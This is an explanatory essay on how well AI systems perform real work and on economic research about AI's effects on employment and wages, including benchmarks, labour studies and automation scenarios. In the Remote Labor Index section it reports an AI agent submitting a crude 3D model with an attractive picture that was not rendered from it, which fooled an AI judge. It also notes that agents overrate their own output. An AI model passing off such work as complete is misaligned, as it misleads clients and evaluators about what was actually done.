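Moravec's paradox still describes the state of AI quite well. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. In November Google DeepMind released a new model that controls robots by turning camera images and instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced it as the company's most capable model of its type. According to a Chinese news report, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026), the model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 per cent of attempts, took down a hanging cup and put it on a table in 75 per cent, and swept rubbish into a dustpan with a brush in 52 per cent.

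The earlier model that DeepMind used for comparison succeeded 29 per cent of the time with the cup and never closed the lid or filled the dustpan. Failing about half the time with a dustpan is poor by human standards, but the improvement from zero suggests that engineers are making progress on a solvable problem.

DeepMind also tried the model in two working Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2, from the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and put them into the matching containers. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time. A second DeepMind model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that DeepMind did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long the task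 took or how fast the line was moving.

Without those details the 96 per cent is hard to interpret. If it applies to each bracket, a container of ten would be entirely correct about two-thirds of the time, and somebody would have to find the mistakes in the rest. The trial also covered only one task with one kind of part, which is much less than a factory worker does in a week.

### Open-ended goals and unusual cases

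Some people accept that machines can carry out instructions but doubt that they could take responsibility for a goal. If the owners of a clinic tell its manager to make the place run better, she has to decide what "better" means, notice that the trouble on Thursdays comes from one consultant's feud with the pharmacy, and answer for the result. Law and custom determine who answers for the result, as with the audit that only a person may sign. But deciding what to aim for and noticing unusual problems are abilities, and there is some evidence about both.

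OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave models the less well-defined task of designing new evaluations of AI, and its researchers rated the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. They did rate newer models' work as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

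Current AI is weak at this work but improving. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company could miss that date by years, but it evidently thinks machines could have judgement.

Unusual cases are difficult both for people and for systems that learn from examples, because examples of them are scarce. But a family doctor may meet a certain rare disease once in her career, while a system trained on the records of thousands of clinics could have hundreds of cases to draw on. When a situation is new to everyone, people and machines must both reason from general knowledge. The open mathematical problems show that AI can sometimes do this, since nobody had a solution for it to imitate, though a proof is easier to check than a plan for a clinic.

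### Time horizons, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which rates the difficulty of tasks AI can handle by how long they take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success. It does not measure how long the AI works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

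In March 2025 the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

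The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

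Two other benchmarks cover a wider range of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark of the same name, which OpenAI built from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, most of them digital. According to the research group Epoch AI, an expert in the field compares the AI's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. In an update to the original results, the best model's work won or tied in roughly 74 per cent of comparisons. That figure comes from the GPT-5 generation of models, so it probably understates what current ones can do.

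The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses freelance projects that clients had paid for. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, there are 240 of them in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development, and together they took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from July 2026, puts Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent, which is 38 projects out of 240. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1 per cent for the same result.)

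### Why high scores and few finished projects coexist

We can't use a time horizon measured on software tasks to predict how many freelance projects an AI will finish. The projects in the Remote Labor Index took professionals 25 hours on average, and most took less, because a few very long ones raise the average. An AI with a time horizon of 27 hours should complete at least half of them if that horizon applied to these projects, but the measured rate was 15.8 per cent. Some of the gap arises because the 27 hours dates from November and the 15.8 per cent from July. But the Center for AI Safety found that an AI's success rate is no lower on the projects that take people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

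One reason for the gap is that METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. Most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success, and METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, which passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9 per cent of projects, compared with 6.25 per cent for the human judges. One client wanted a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not rendered from it. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in professional software, which AI agents are still bad at operating. Developers also have less to train on when automatic checks are this unreliable.

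AI also does better when it gets all the information it needs. METR designs its tasks so that someone new to the project can do them. This is fair to the AI, but in most jobs people rely on past conversations and on knowing the code. An eight-hour METR task is one that would take a new hire or an outside contractor eight hours. Missing context matters more for work inside a company. It cannot explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, because those projects also come with a brief and all the files.

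Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports results that OpenAI published for tasks its staff delegated to AI agents. The agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed on 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running models. They therefore succeeded about half the time on those research tasks, which were a small fraction of the 27 hours that METR measured.

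Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that, at 80 per cent success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. These ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the METR horizons from a general index of AI capability and some of the tasks that employees delegate may be impossible for anybody. Even if the ratios are three times too high, the horizon on real work would be less than a tenth of the benchmark one.

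The remaining reason is reliability. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it fails half the time. METR found that on tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who doesn't know which tasks are in which group has to check everything.

Even small error rates add up over a long project. An AI that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time will get all 20 steps of a project right only 54 per cent of the time if nobody corrects its errors. People make mistakes at similar rates in plenty of work, but they often notice and fix them. The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output. It got better results by adding a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

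These obstacles are reasons to expect full automation later than benchmark scores would suggest, but not reasons to think it can never happen. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in about nine months.

### What remains impossible

Machines cannot do work that by definition requires a human performer. A machine may cover 100 metres faster than any sprinter, but it cannot win the Olympic final, because the event is a race between people. Such work depends on audiences and customers wanting a person to do it, and better machines would not change that.

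With that work set aside, clear examples are hard to find. Some problems are provably beyond any computer. For instance, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But unless Penrose is right, people have no general method for this either, and it is nobody's job. To show that a real job is out of reach, one would have to name a result that people achieve and explain which premise of the argument fails for it. Furman's briefing for the president does not meet this standard, because a machine could in principle choose the same facts, read the president's face and answer the same questions. The president might still refuse to listen to it, but that would be the president's choice rather than a limit on what the machine could do.

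The hardest cases are jobs in which the customer is paying for the worker's inner state. A widow may go to a bereavement counsellor so that she can sleep and eat again, and a machine could achieve that. But she may also want to talk to someone who feels something when she describes her husband. This doesn't require a human by definition, since any creature with the right feelings would do. Whether a machine could have those feelings depends on what consciousness is. The argument from physics doesn't settle that, because it covers only what a counsellor says and does.

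## What has AI done to employment so far, and what do economists expect?

By mid-2026, AI had not caused widespread job losses in the United States. The main change so far is that employers have cut back on hiring people in their early twenties for work that AI can do, such as programming and customer service. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

Most firms have only begun to use AI. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Chicago Booth Review. But *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites US Census Bureau data showing that only 18 per cent of firms, employing 32 per cent of workers, used AI in late 2025. Census figures reported in December 2026 put the share of firms at about a quarter. Firms that use AI also use it for only part of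 their work. The paper's starting values for mid-2026 imply that AI did or helped with about 1.4 per cent of all work in the US economy.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI has affected employment comes from ADP, a large American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees, month by month. Its August 2026 update compares occupations with high and low exposure to AI from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by about 19 per cent relative to the others, compared with 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

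Firms reduced the number of young workers in exposed occupations by hiring less. Young workers already in these occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, so the decline mostly affected people who were never hired. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 2 per cent.

Critics quickly proposed other causes. Fortune (2026) lists higher interest rates, overhiring by technology companies, remote work and the disruption of the pandemic. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, only eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so timing alone cannot separate the two. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead use the fact that some occupations are more sensitive to interest rates than others. If rates were the real cause, the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations should shrink once the comparison allows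 for that sensitivity. They did the same for remote work and for the share of workers with a college degree:

| What the comparison allows for | Employment growth at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth of occupations minus least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

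Controlling for interest rates barely changes the gap, although the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations also changes little. Controlling for education halves the gap, and with all three controls the remaining gap could be due to chance. The pandemic may have damaged the education of recent graduates, in which case much of the gap has nothing to do with AI. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education hides part of AI's effect.

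The pandemic also makes it harder to choose a starting point for comparison. By mid-2020, young people's employment had grown 13 points more in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed ones. This difference has since fallen by about 30 points. A return to normal could explain the first 13 points of the fall, which had happened by November 2022, but not the other 17.

Data on how people use AI gives some reason to think that AI is part of the cause. Anthropic publishes data on whether people have its model Claude do a task for them or work on it with them. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly does the task, but did not fall in the same way where it mostly helps. Interest rates and remote work don't readily explain that pattern. Even so, Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

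The 19 per cent figure may also be too high for the country as a whole, because ADP's clients are larger than average. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large Census survey, and a 2-point gap is small enough to be chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, used separate government records and found that hiring of early-career workers fell suddenly relative to that of older workers in the same industries around ChatGPT's release. Tucker estimates that interest rates explain at most a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment up to mid-2025. However, the suddenness of the drop slightly weakens the AI explanation, because few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks.

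### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not

Studies that compare occupations have trouble separating the effects of AI from other influences on those occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, avoid this problem by comparing people within an occupation. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations that included accountants, software developers and teachers, and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Higher interest rates should affect two accountants similarly whether or not they use a chatbot, so a gap in pay or hours that opened between users and non-users after November 2022 would point to AI.

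Humlum and Vestergaard found no such gap. Chatbot users earned 4 to 9 per cent more than similar non-users, but that difference predated ChatGPT. After allowing for this, they can rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent on earnings or hours, even though many users reported saving time. Young people's employment fell in several of the occupations, as in the United States, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. About 43 per cent of workplaces encouraged them, and the data are consistent with this reducing young workers' share of jobs there by at most a third of a percentage point. Adoption could therefore explain at most 0.14 percentage points of a total fall of about 0.6 points.

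This method can miss AI's effects on firms that haven't adopted it. If a firm stops hiring juniors because its managers *expect* AI to do the work soon, it counts as a non-adopter and makes the adopters look normal by comparison. Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons to think such spillovers are small, including that nearly all non-users said AI had not changed their earnings. Those answers are reassuring about people with jobs but provide little evidence about people who weren't hired.

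*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a newer working paper from Denmark's central bank, found a clear effect on employment. It estimated the employment trend in 2021 and 2022 of firms that first used AI in 2023, then measured how far they departed from it. Compared with non-adopters in the same industry and month, the adopters had fallen 6 per cent behind after two years and 11 per cent behind by late 2025. Firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff account for the whole gap. They hired less, mostly in occupations exposed to AI, and wages did not change.

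Timing explains part of the disagreement. Humlum and Vestergaard's records end in December 2024, and much of the gap in the central bank's data opened after that. But that gap was already 6 per cent after two years, more than Humlum and Vestergaard's limit of 2 per cent. The studies also define adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard use what workers said in late 2024 about their employer's policy, while the other study uses what firms reported in 2023. A workplace that began to encourage chatbots in autumn 2024 would count as an adopter in Humlum and Vestergaard's study, though it had hardly had time to change its hiring. Bonin and colleagues make no causal claim, because a firm that plans to stay small may buy AI for that reason.

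Results from other countries depend on which companies adopt AI. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, while total employment at firms that use AI intensively was no different from that at other firms. WICPA's *Research suggests jobs may be safer at companies that embrace AI* (2026) describes a study of nearly 22,000 American companies in which those that spent more on AI grew their workforce by an average of 10 per cent over two years. Many of these were fast-growing, venture-backed companies that would probably have been hiring anyway.

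*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, by Fairlie and Wu (2026), found that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was not unusually high in June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates look for jobs, compared with earlier summers. It also had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Adding those who wanted a job but were not searching did not change the result. These findings limit how large AI's effect on graduates' employment can be, but they don't contradict the payroll data, since a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and works in a café is not unemployed. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, also found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and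 concluded that AI had affected overall unemployment only slightly.

Hiring of young people into jobs exposed to AI has very likely slowed, and AI is probably one of the reasons. How much of the slowdown it caused is still unknown.

### Why faster coding has not produced as much more software

Large gains on one task can lead to much smaller gains in what a firm sells. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent.

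Writing code is only part of making software, which could by itself explain a difference of this size. Suppose a team takes ten working days to produce a release, spending 3.5 days writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. If AI lets the team write code 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180 per cent), the writing takes 1.25 days and the whole release takes 7.75. The team can then produce about 29 per cent more releases. Even if writing code took no time, the team could produce only 54 per cent more.

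AI also creates new work. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 85 per cent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some had new tasks because of AI, and about 35 per cent of those tasks were checking its output or making sure its use followed the rules. Teachers, for example, now spend time detecting AI-written homework.

This helps explain why employers have not cut staff in proportion to the time AI saves. But it protects jobs only while the other stages need people.

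### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues built a model to estimate how different rates of AI progress would affect the US economy by 2030. Their paper comes from Anthropic's research institute and doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

The model divides the economy's work into tasks, and each task into individual instances, such as reviewing one contract. A scenario sets how much of this work AI can do, how often people use it for that work, how much more productive it makes them, and how often it replaces the worker instead of helping. It also sets how many new tasks appear for people to do. The model assumes that tasks complement each other, so making one cheaper raises demand for the rest.

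Cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62 per cent of workers, and AI directly affects only these jobs. People who lose a cognitive job look for work in both cognitive and other occupations, but switching between the two is hard, and many are unemployed while they search.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
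| **Assumptions** | | | | |
| Cognitive work done with AI | none | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Productivity gain on that work | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
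| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger than it would have been without AI, but workers' total earnings are almost exactly the same. The gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 per cent higher. Cognitive workers lose about as much as other workers gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that compensating cognitive workers for their loss would take a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.

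Even this scenario is far from full automation. AI can do about 80 per cent of cognitive work, but people use it for only 60 per cent of that. As a result, it does or helps with about half of cognitive work and 30 per cent of all work. Almost nine in ten people in the labour force still have jobs.

The model also leaves out advanced robots, so its extreme scenario is extreme only about software. Electricians and builders earn a third more in that scenario because demand for their work rises in a richer economy and AI cannot do that work. If robots could wire houses, those raises would be in doubt, and displaced programmers could no longer count on finding work in the trades.

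Some of the results rest heavily on assumptions that nobody has measured well. The unemployment figures depend on cognitive wages adjusting slowly. If those wages could fall freely, only 2.6 per cent of cognitive workers would be unemployed in the extreme scenario, but cognitive wages would be 42 per cent lower than without AI. If investors added machines and data centres more slowly than in the model, the average wage would be 9 per cent lower than without AI instead of 10 per cent higher.

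Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model for general readers, describes outside economists' criticisms of a draft. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible.

### What forecasters expect

Most economists expect something much milder than the extreme scenario. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, the general public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only about 2.5 per cent a year and a small fall in labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job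 or are looking for one. That share was 62.6 per cent in 2025 and would be falling anyway as the population ages.

The survey also asked economists about a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Karger and colleagues report that economists gave this a 14 per cent chance. If it happened, they expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). They also expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80 per cent of the country's wealth, the highest share since 1939.

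InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives economists' forecasts of labour force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, in 2050. They expect 59 per cent if AI progress is slow, 57 per cent if it is moderate and 55 per cent if it is rapid. AI would account for about half of the fall under rapid progress, or some 10 million jobs. Economists disagreed widely about rapid progress, with forecasts running from 45.5 per cent at the 10th percentile to 61 per cent at the 90th. Even the lower figure would leave nearly half of adults in the labour force.

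These economists expected 3.5 per cent growth from AI that is also good at physical tasks, while the extreme scenario reaches 15 per cent without advanced robots. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it will arrive. Better benchmark results would therefore resolve only a small part of this disagreement.

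The forecasts also predate the mathematical results that Todd describes. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* dates the survey to between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents might now think rapid progress is more likely, though they would not necessarily change their minds about its effects.

Employers expect AI to change employment only slightly in the near term. In *Firm data on AI*, a survey of senior executives in several countries, executives predicted that AI would reduce employment by 0.7 per cent over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

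### What the data can show about full automation

Employment data show that AI has not yet put large numbers of people out of work, but they show much less about where automation will end. Korinek and colleagues point out that muted effects could mean either that AI will never change the economy very much or that a large change has only begun. Their three scenarios share the same starting point in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027, so even in the extreme scenario unemployment today would be roughly what it is now. If AI is involved in only 1.4 per cent of the economy's work, even very large effects on that work would be hard to find in national statistics. Edhan and Hellman's formula also shows that jobs made up of many tasks tend to disappear late in automation.

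New kinds of work are an important reason people who lost jobs to earlier machines found others. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, cited by Korinek and colleagues, estimate that new tasks for American workers roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987. From 1987 to 2017, there were only about half as many new tasks as automated ones. Employment still grew in that period, partly because the country grew richer and bought more of the work that machines could not do.

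The past two centuries provide strong evidence about how machines that can do only some tasks affect employment. A loom could not repair looms or sell cloth, so when weaving became cheap, people did the additional repairing and selling. The same will happen with AI as long as new tasks need abilities that it lacks. But an AI that could do every existing task could probably do most new ones as soon as somebody thought of them, so new tasks would no longer imply new jobs.

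Some of the new work that AI has created could be short-lived. Danish workers report drafting policies for AI use and reviewing what AI writes, and AI is improving quickly at text tasks like these. The Center for AI Safety found that a second AI agent can already do some of the reviewing. A firm will hire a person to check AI-drafted contracts only while a person does it better or more cheaply than AI, or while the law requires a person to do it.

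## If machines could do everything, would it still pay to employ people?

A firm may have good reason to hire a person for work that a machine does better, because the machine may be more valuable doing other work. Economists who accept that AI could do everything still disagree about whether the person's job would pay enough to live on.

### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage belongs to the producer who gives up least of other things to do a task, even if someone else does the task better. Noah Smith, who writes about economics, gives an example in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay from 2024 that he reissued in 2026. A certain amount of compute can run either an AI doctor for an appointment worth $1,000 or an AI engineer who does $2,000 worth of work. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Smith doesn't say how much engineering she could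 do in the same hour, so suppose it is worth $50:

| | Medicine | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Human doctor | $200 | $50 |

Suppose an AI can produce $2,000 worth of engineering or $1,000 worth of medicine in the time a doctor can produce $50 worth of engineering or $200 worth of medicine. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two dollars' worth of engineering for each dollar's worth of medicine, while the doctor gives up only 25 cents' worth. Together they produce $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, but only $1,050 if they swap. To use the AI for an appointment worth $1,000, a clinic would have to outbid an engineering firm willing to pay up to $2,000 for the same compute. The clinic would lose money, so it hires the doctor instead.

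The doctor keeps her job because there is not enough compute to do everything. Smith argues that there never will be, because a society made richer by AI will spend more on the things AI does best, so using compute for anything else will always mean giving up some of those things. He is right that compute will always have some other use, but the doctor's job depends on that use staying more valuable than medicine, which may stop being true as compute grows.

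### Why horses lost their work

Korinek (2024) points out in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that horses and people have always had comparative advantages and still do, yet the combustion engine made horses far less valuable. According to Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026), the United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, but by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left on farms. The theory of comparative advantage implies that both sides gain from trading with each other, but it doesn't establish how large the gain is or whether it will shrink.

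Smith accepts this objection. He explains that horses needed urban land for their stables and people's time for their care, and after the car arrived both were more profitable in other uses. Suppose a horse earns its owner $10 a day by hauling goods and costs $8 a day to keep. If rising rents raise that cost to $12, the owner will sell the horse, even though hauling is still what it does best. People also need land and energy, and data centres compete with them for both.

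Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, concludes that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee wages high enough to buy food. He notes that anyone can find a job by agreeing to work for almost nothing. He guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

Barnett's forecast is about wages, not whether people will starve. Unlike horses, people can own shares, vote for benefits and receive charity. The comparison with horses is therefore much better as a warning about pay than as a prediction of how people would live.

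### Where the saved money goes

In his *Economic Forces* essay, Brian Albrecht argues that the comparison with horses understates how much would have to happen before human labour became worthless. The price of a cup of coffee helps pay a barista, a roaster, a lorry driver and a farmer, as well as the people who built the lorry. For demand for labour to fall to zero, AI would have to replace the workers at every stage of producing everything people buy.

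Albrecht asks what buyers will do with the money they save when AI makes a product cheaper. As manufactured goods became cheaper during the twentieth century, Americans spent more of their income on services such as healthcare and restaurant meals. Services now account for about two-thirds of consumer spending, and a larger part of their price goes to workers than is the case for manufactured goods. Horses had one main kind of work, so they had no other industry to move to when engines took it over.

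Albrecht also calculates a minimum share of spending that would go to workers. Suppose AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy and workers earn nothing there. If the other 15 per cent of spending goes to services such as surgery, elder care and skilled trades, and at least 30 per cent of that pays for human labour, workers receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent, of all spending. Workers now receive about 60 per cent of US national income, so at that minimum, total pay would stay at its present level only if the economy grew about thirteenfold.

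The multiplication is correct, but the 15 and 30 per cent are assumptions. Philip Trammell expects AI to keep inventing new products that compete with human services for people's spending. Albrecht answers that these products would have to outcompete every kind of human service at once. That is a good reply to the prediction that demand for labour will be exactly zero, but wages could become very low long before that.

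He also concedes that if AI were a perfect substitute for people, any cost advantage would be enough to shift all work to AI, but he argues that this will not happen soon. The important question about full automation is how it would affect wages if it did happen.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out the consequences of AI that can do all the work people do. He assumes that any kind of work takes a finite amount of compute to replicate, and that the world's compute grows without limit. For physical work, "compute" also includes the energy the machines need.

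Bottleneck work is work that must expand, or become ever more valuable, for the economy to keep growing. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, and advancing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed as the economy grows, and its price still won't rise without limit. He suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges as examples, and says academic economics may be another. These are only illustrations, because what counts as a bottleneck depends on what people will want in the future.

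In this model, AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose AI designs houses and people build them. If compute doubles, AI can produce twice as many designs, but the builders can't put up any more houses, so the extra designs are worthless. The economy gains more if some of the new compute runs robots that build houses, though people may go on building beside them. The same reasoning applies whenever compute grows and some essential work does not.

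This is compatible with comparative advantage, the theory David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. The theory seems to imply that AI would do the designing and people the building, but Ricardo showed only that at least one of two countries will specialise. If one country is much larger than the other, as AI would be in this comparison, it makes both goods, and its own costs determine their relative price.

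In Smith's example, the AI did only engineering because engineering was worth twice as much as medicine. As compute grows, AI does the most valuable engineering first, and further engineering adds less. Once the same amount of compute adds only $1,000 in engineering, as much as it would in medicine, AI starts to see patients too. The human doctor can still work. Her appointment is worth a fifth of the AI's, so it saves a fifth of that compute, worth $200. She earns that $200, so her pay now depends on the price of compute.

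Supplementary work may stay human because people's wages are lower than the cost of the compute needed to replace them. Suppose it would take $300 worth of compute to replace a violinist for an hour, and there are so many violinists that they earn $40 an hour. Employing the violinist is cheaper, so a machine would replace her only if her wage rose above $300 an hour.

### Why the cost of compute caps wages

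For both kinds of work, a person's wage can't exceed the value of the compute needed to replace her. If a machine would need 50 units of compute an hour to do her job, and each unit is worth $2 in its best other use, she can earn at most $100 an hour. People who can do several kinds of work are worth most in the one where replacing them would take the most compute.

Smith imagines a society so rich that people happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. In Restrepo's model, even patients this rich would pay a human doctor that much only if an equally good AI appointment cost at least as much.

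The cap leaves out any human premium, the extra amount buyers pay because a person did the work. Restrepo treats the "human touch" as a quality that enough additional compute can make up for. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published comment on his paper, doubt that compute can do this for athletes, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. They add that his results about growth still hold, because an economy can grow without limit while a few such jobs stay human.

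If better software halved the compute needed for every kind of work, each unit of compute would produce twice as much and be worth twice as much, so wages would not change. If it halved the compute needed for only one occupation, the cap on that occupation's pay would fall by about half.

### Labour's share of income

In the simplest version of the model, in which all work is bottleneck work, compute and people end up producing the same things side by side. Call the machines' compute Q, and let H be the compute it would take to replace all human workers. Output is then proportional to Q + H, and workers' share of it is:

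H ÷ (Q + H)

With supplementary work that machines don't do, the share is lower, because that work pays less than the compute that would replace it. The formula therefore gives the most that workers can receive. If each unit of compute produces $1 of output, and it would take 100 units to replace all workers, the results are:

| Machine compute | Total output | Total wages | Labour share, at most |
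|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | $1,100 | $100 | 9% |
| 100,000 | $100,100 | $100 | 0.1% |

Total wages are $100 in every row. The labour share falls because output grows and almost all of the growth goes to the owners of compute, so workers become poorer only relative to those owners.

How soon this might happen depends on H. Restrepo uses the human brain as a guide, citing estimates that it performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second. He estimates that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. On the low estimate for the brain, eight billion brains would perform 8 × 10²⁵, or 80,000 times as much. Machine compute would have to double about 16 times to match that, and about 23 times to match the high estimate. Restrepo suggests that machine compute could reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run, and the labour share would then be indistinguishable from zero.

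These figures are very uncertain. An AI may need much more compute than a brain to do a job, or much less, as a pocket calculator does for long division. The labour share also approaches zero without ever reaching it. The newsletter Empiricrafting summarises two economists' discussion of the paper. One thought a big decline in the labour share was likely, but a share of zero was implausible in any finite time. The other doubted that we can learn much about the next 100 years from results about the distant limit.

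### How wages can rise while the share falls

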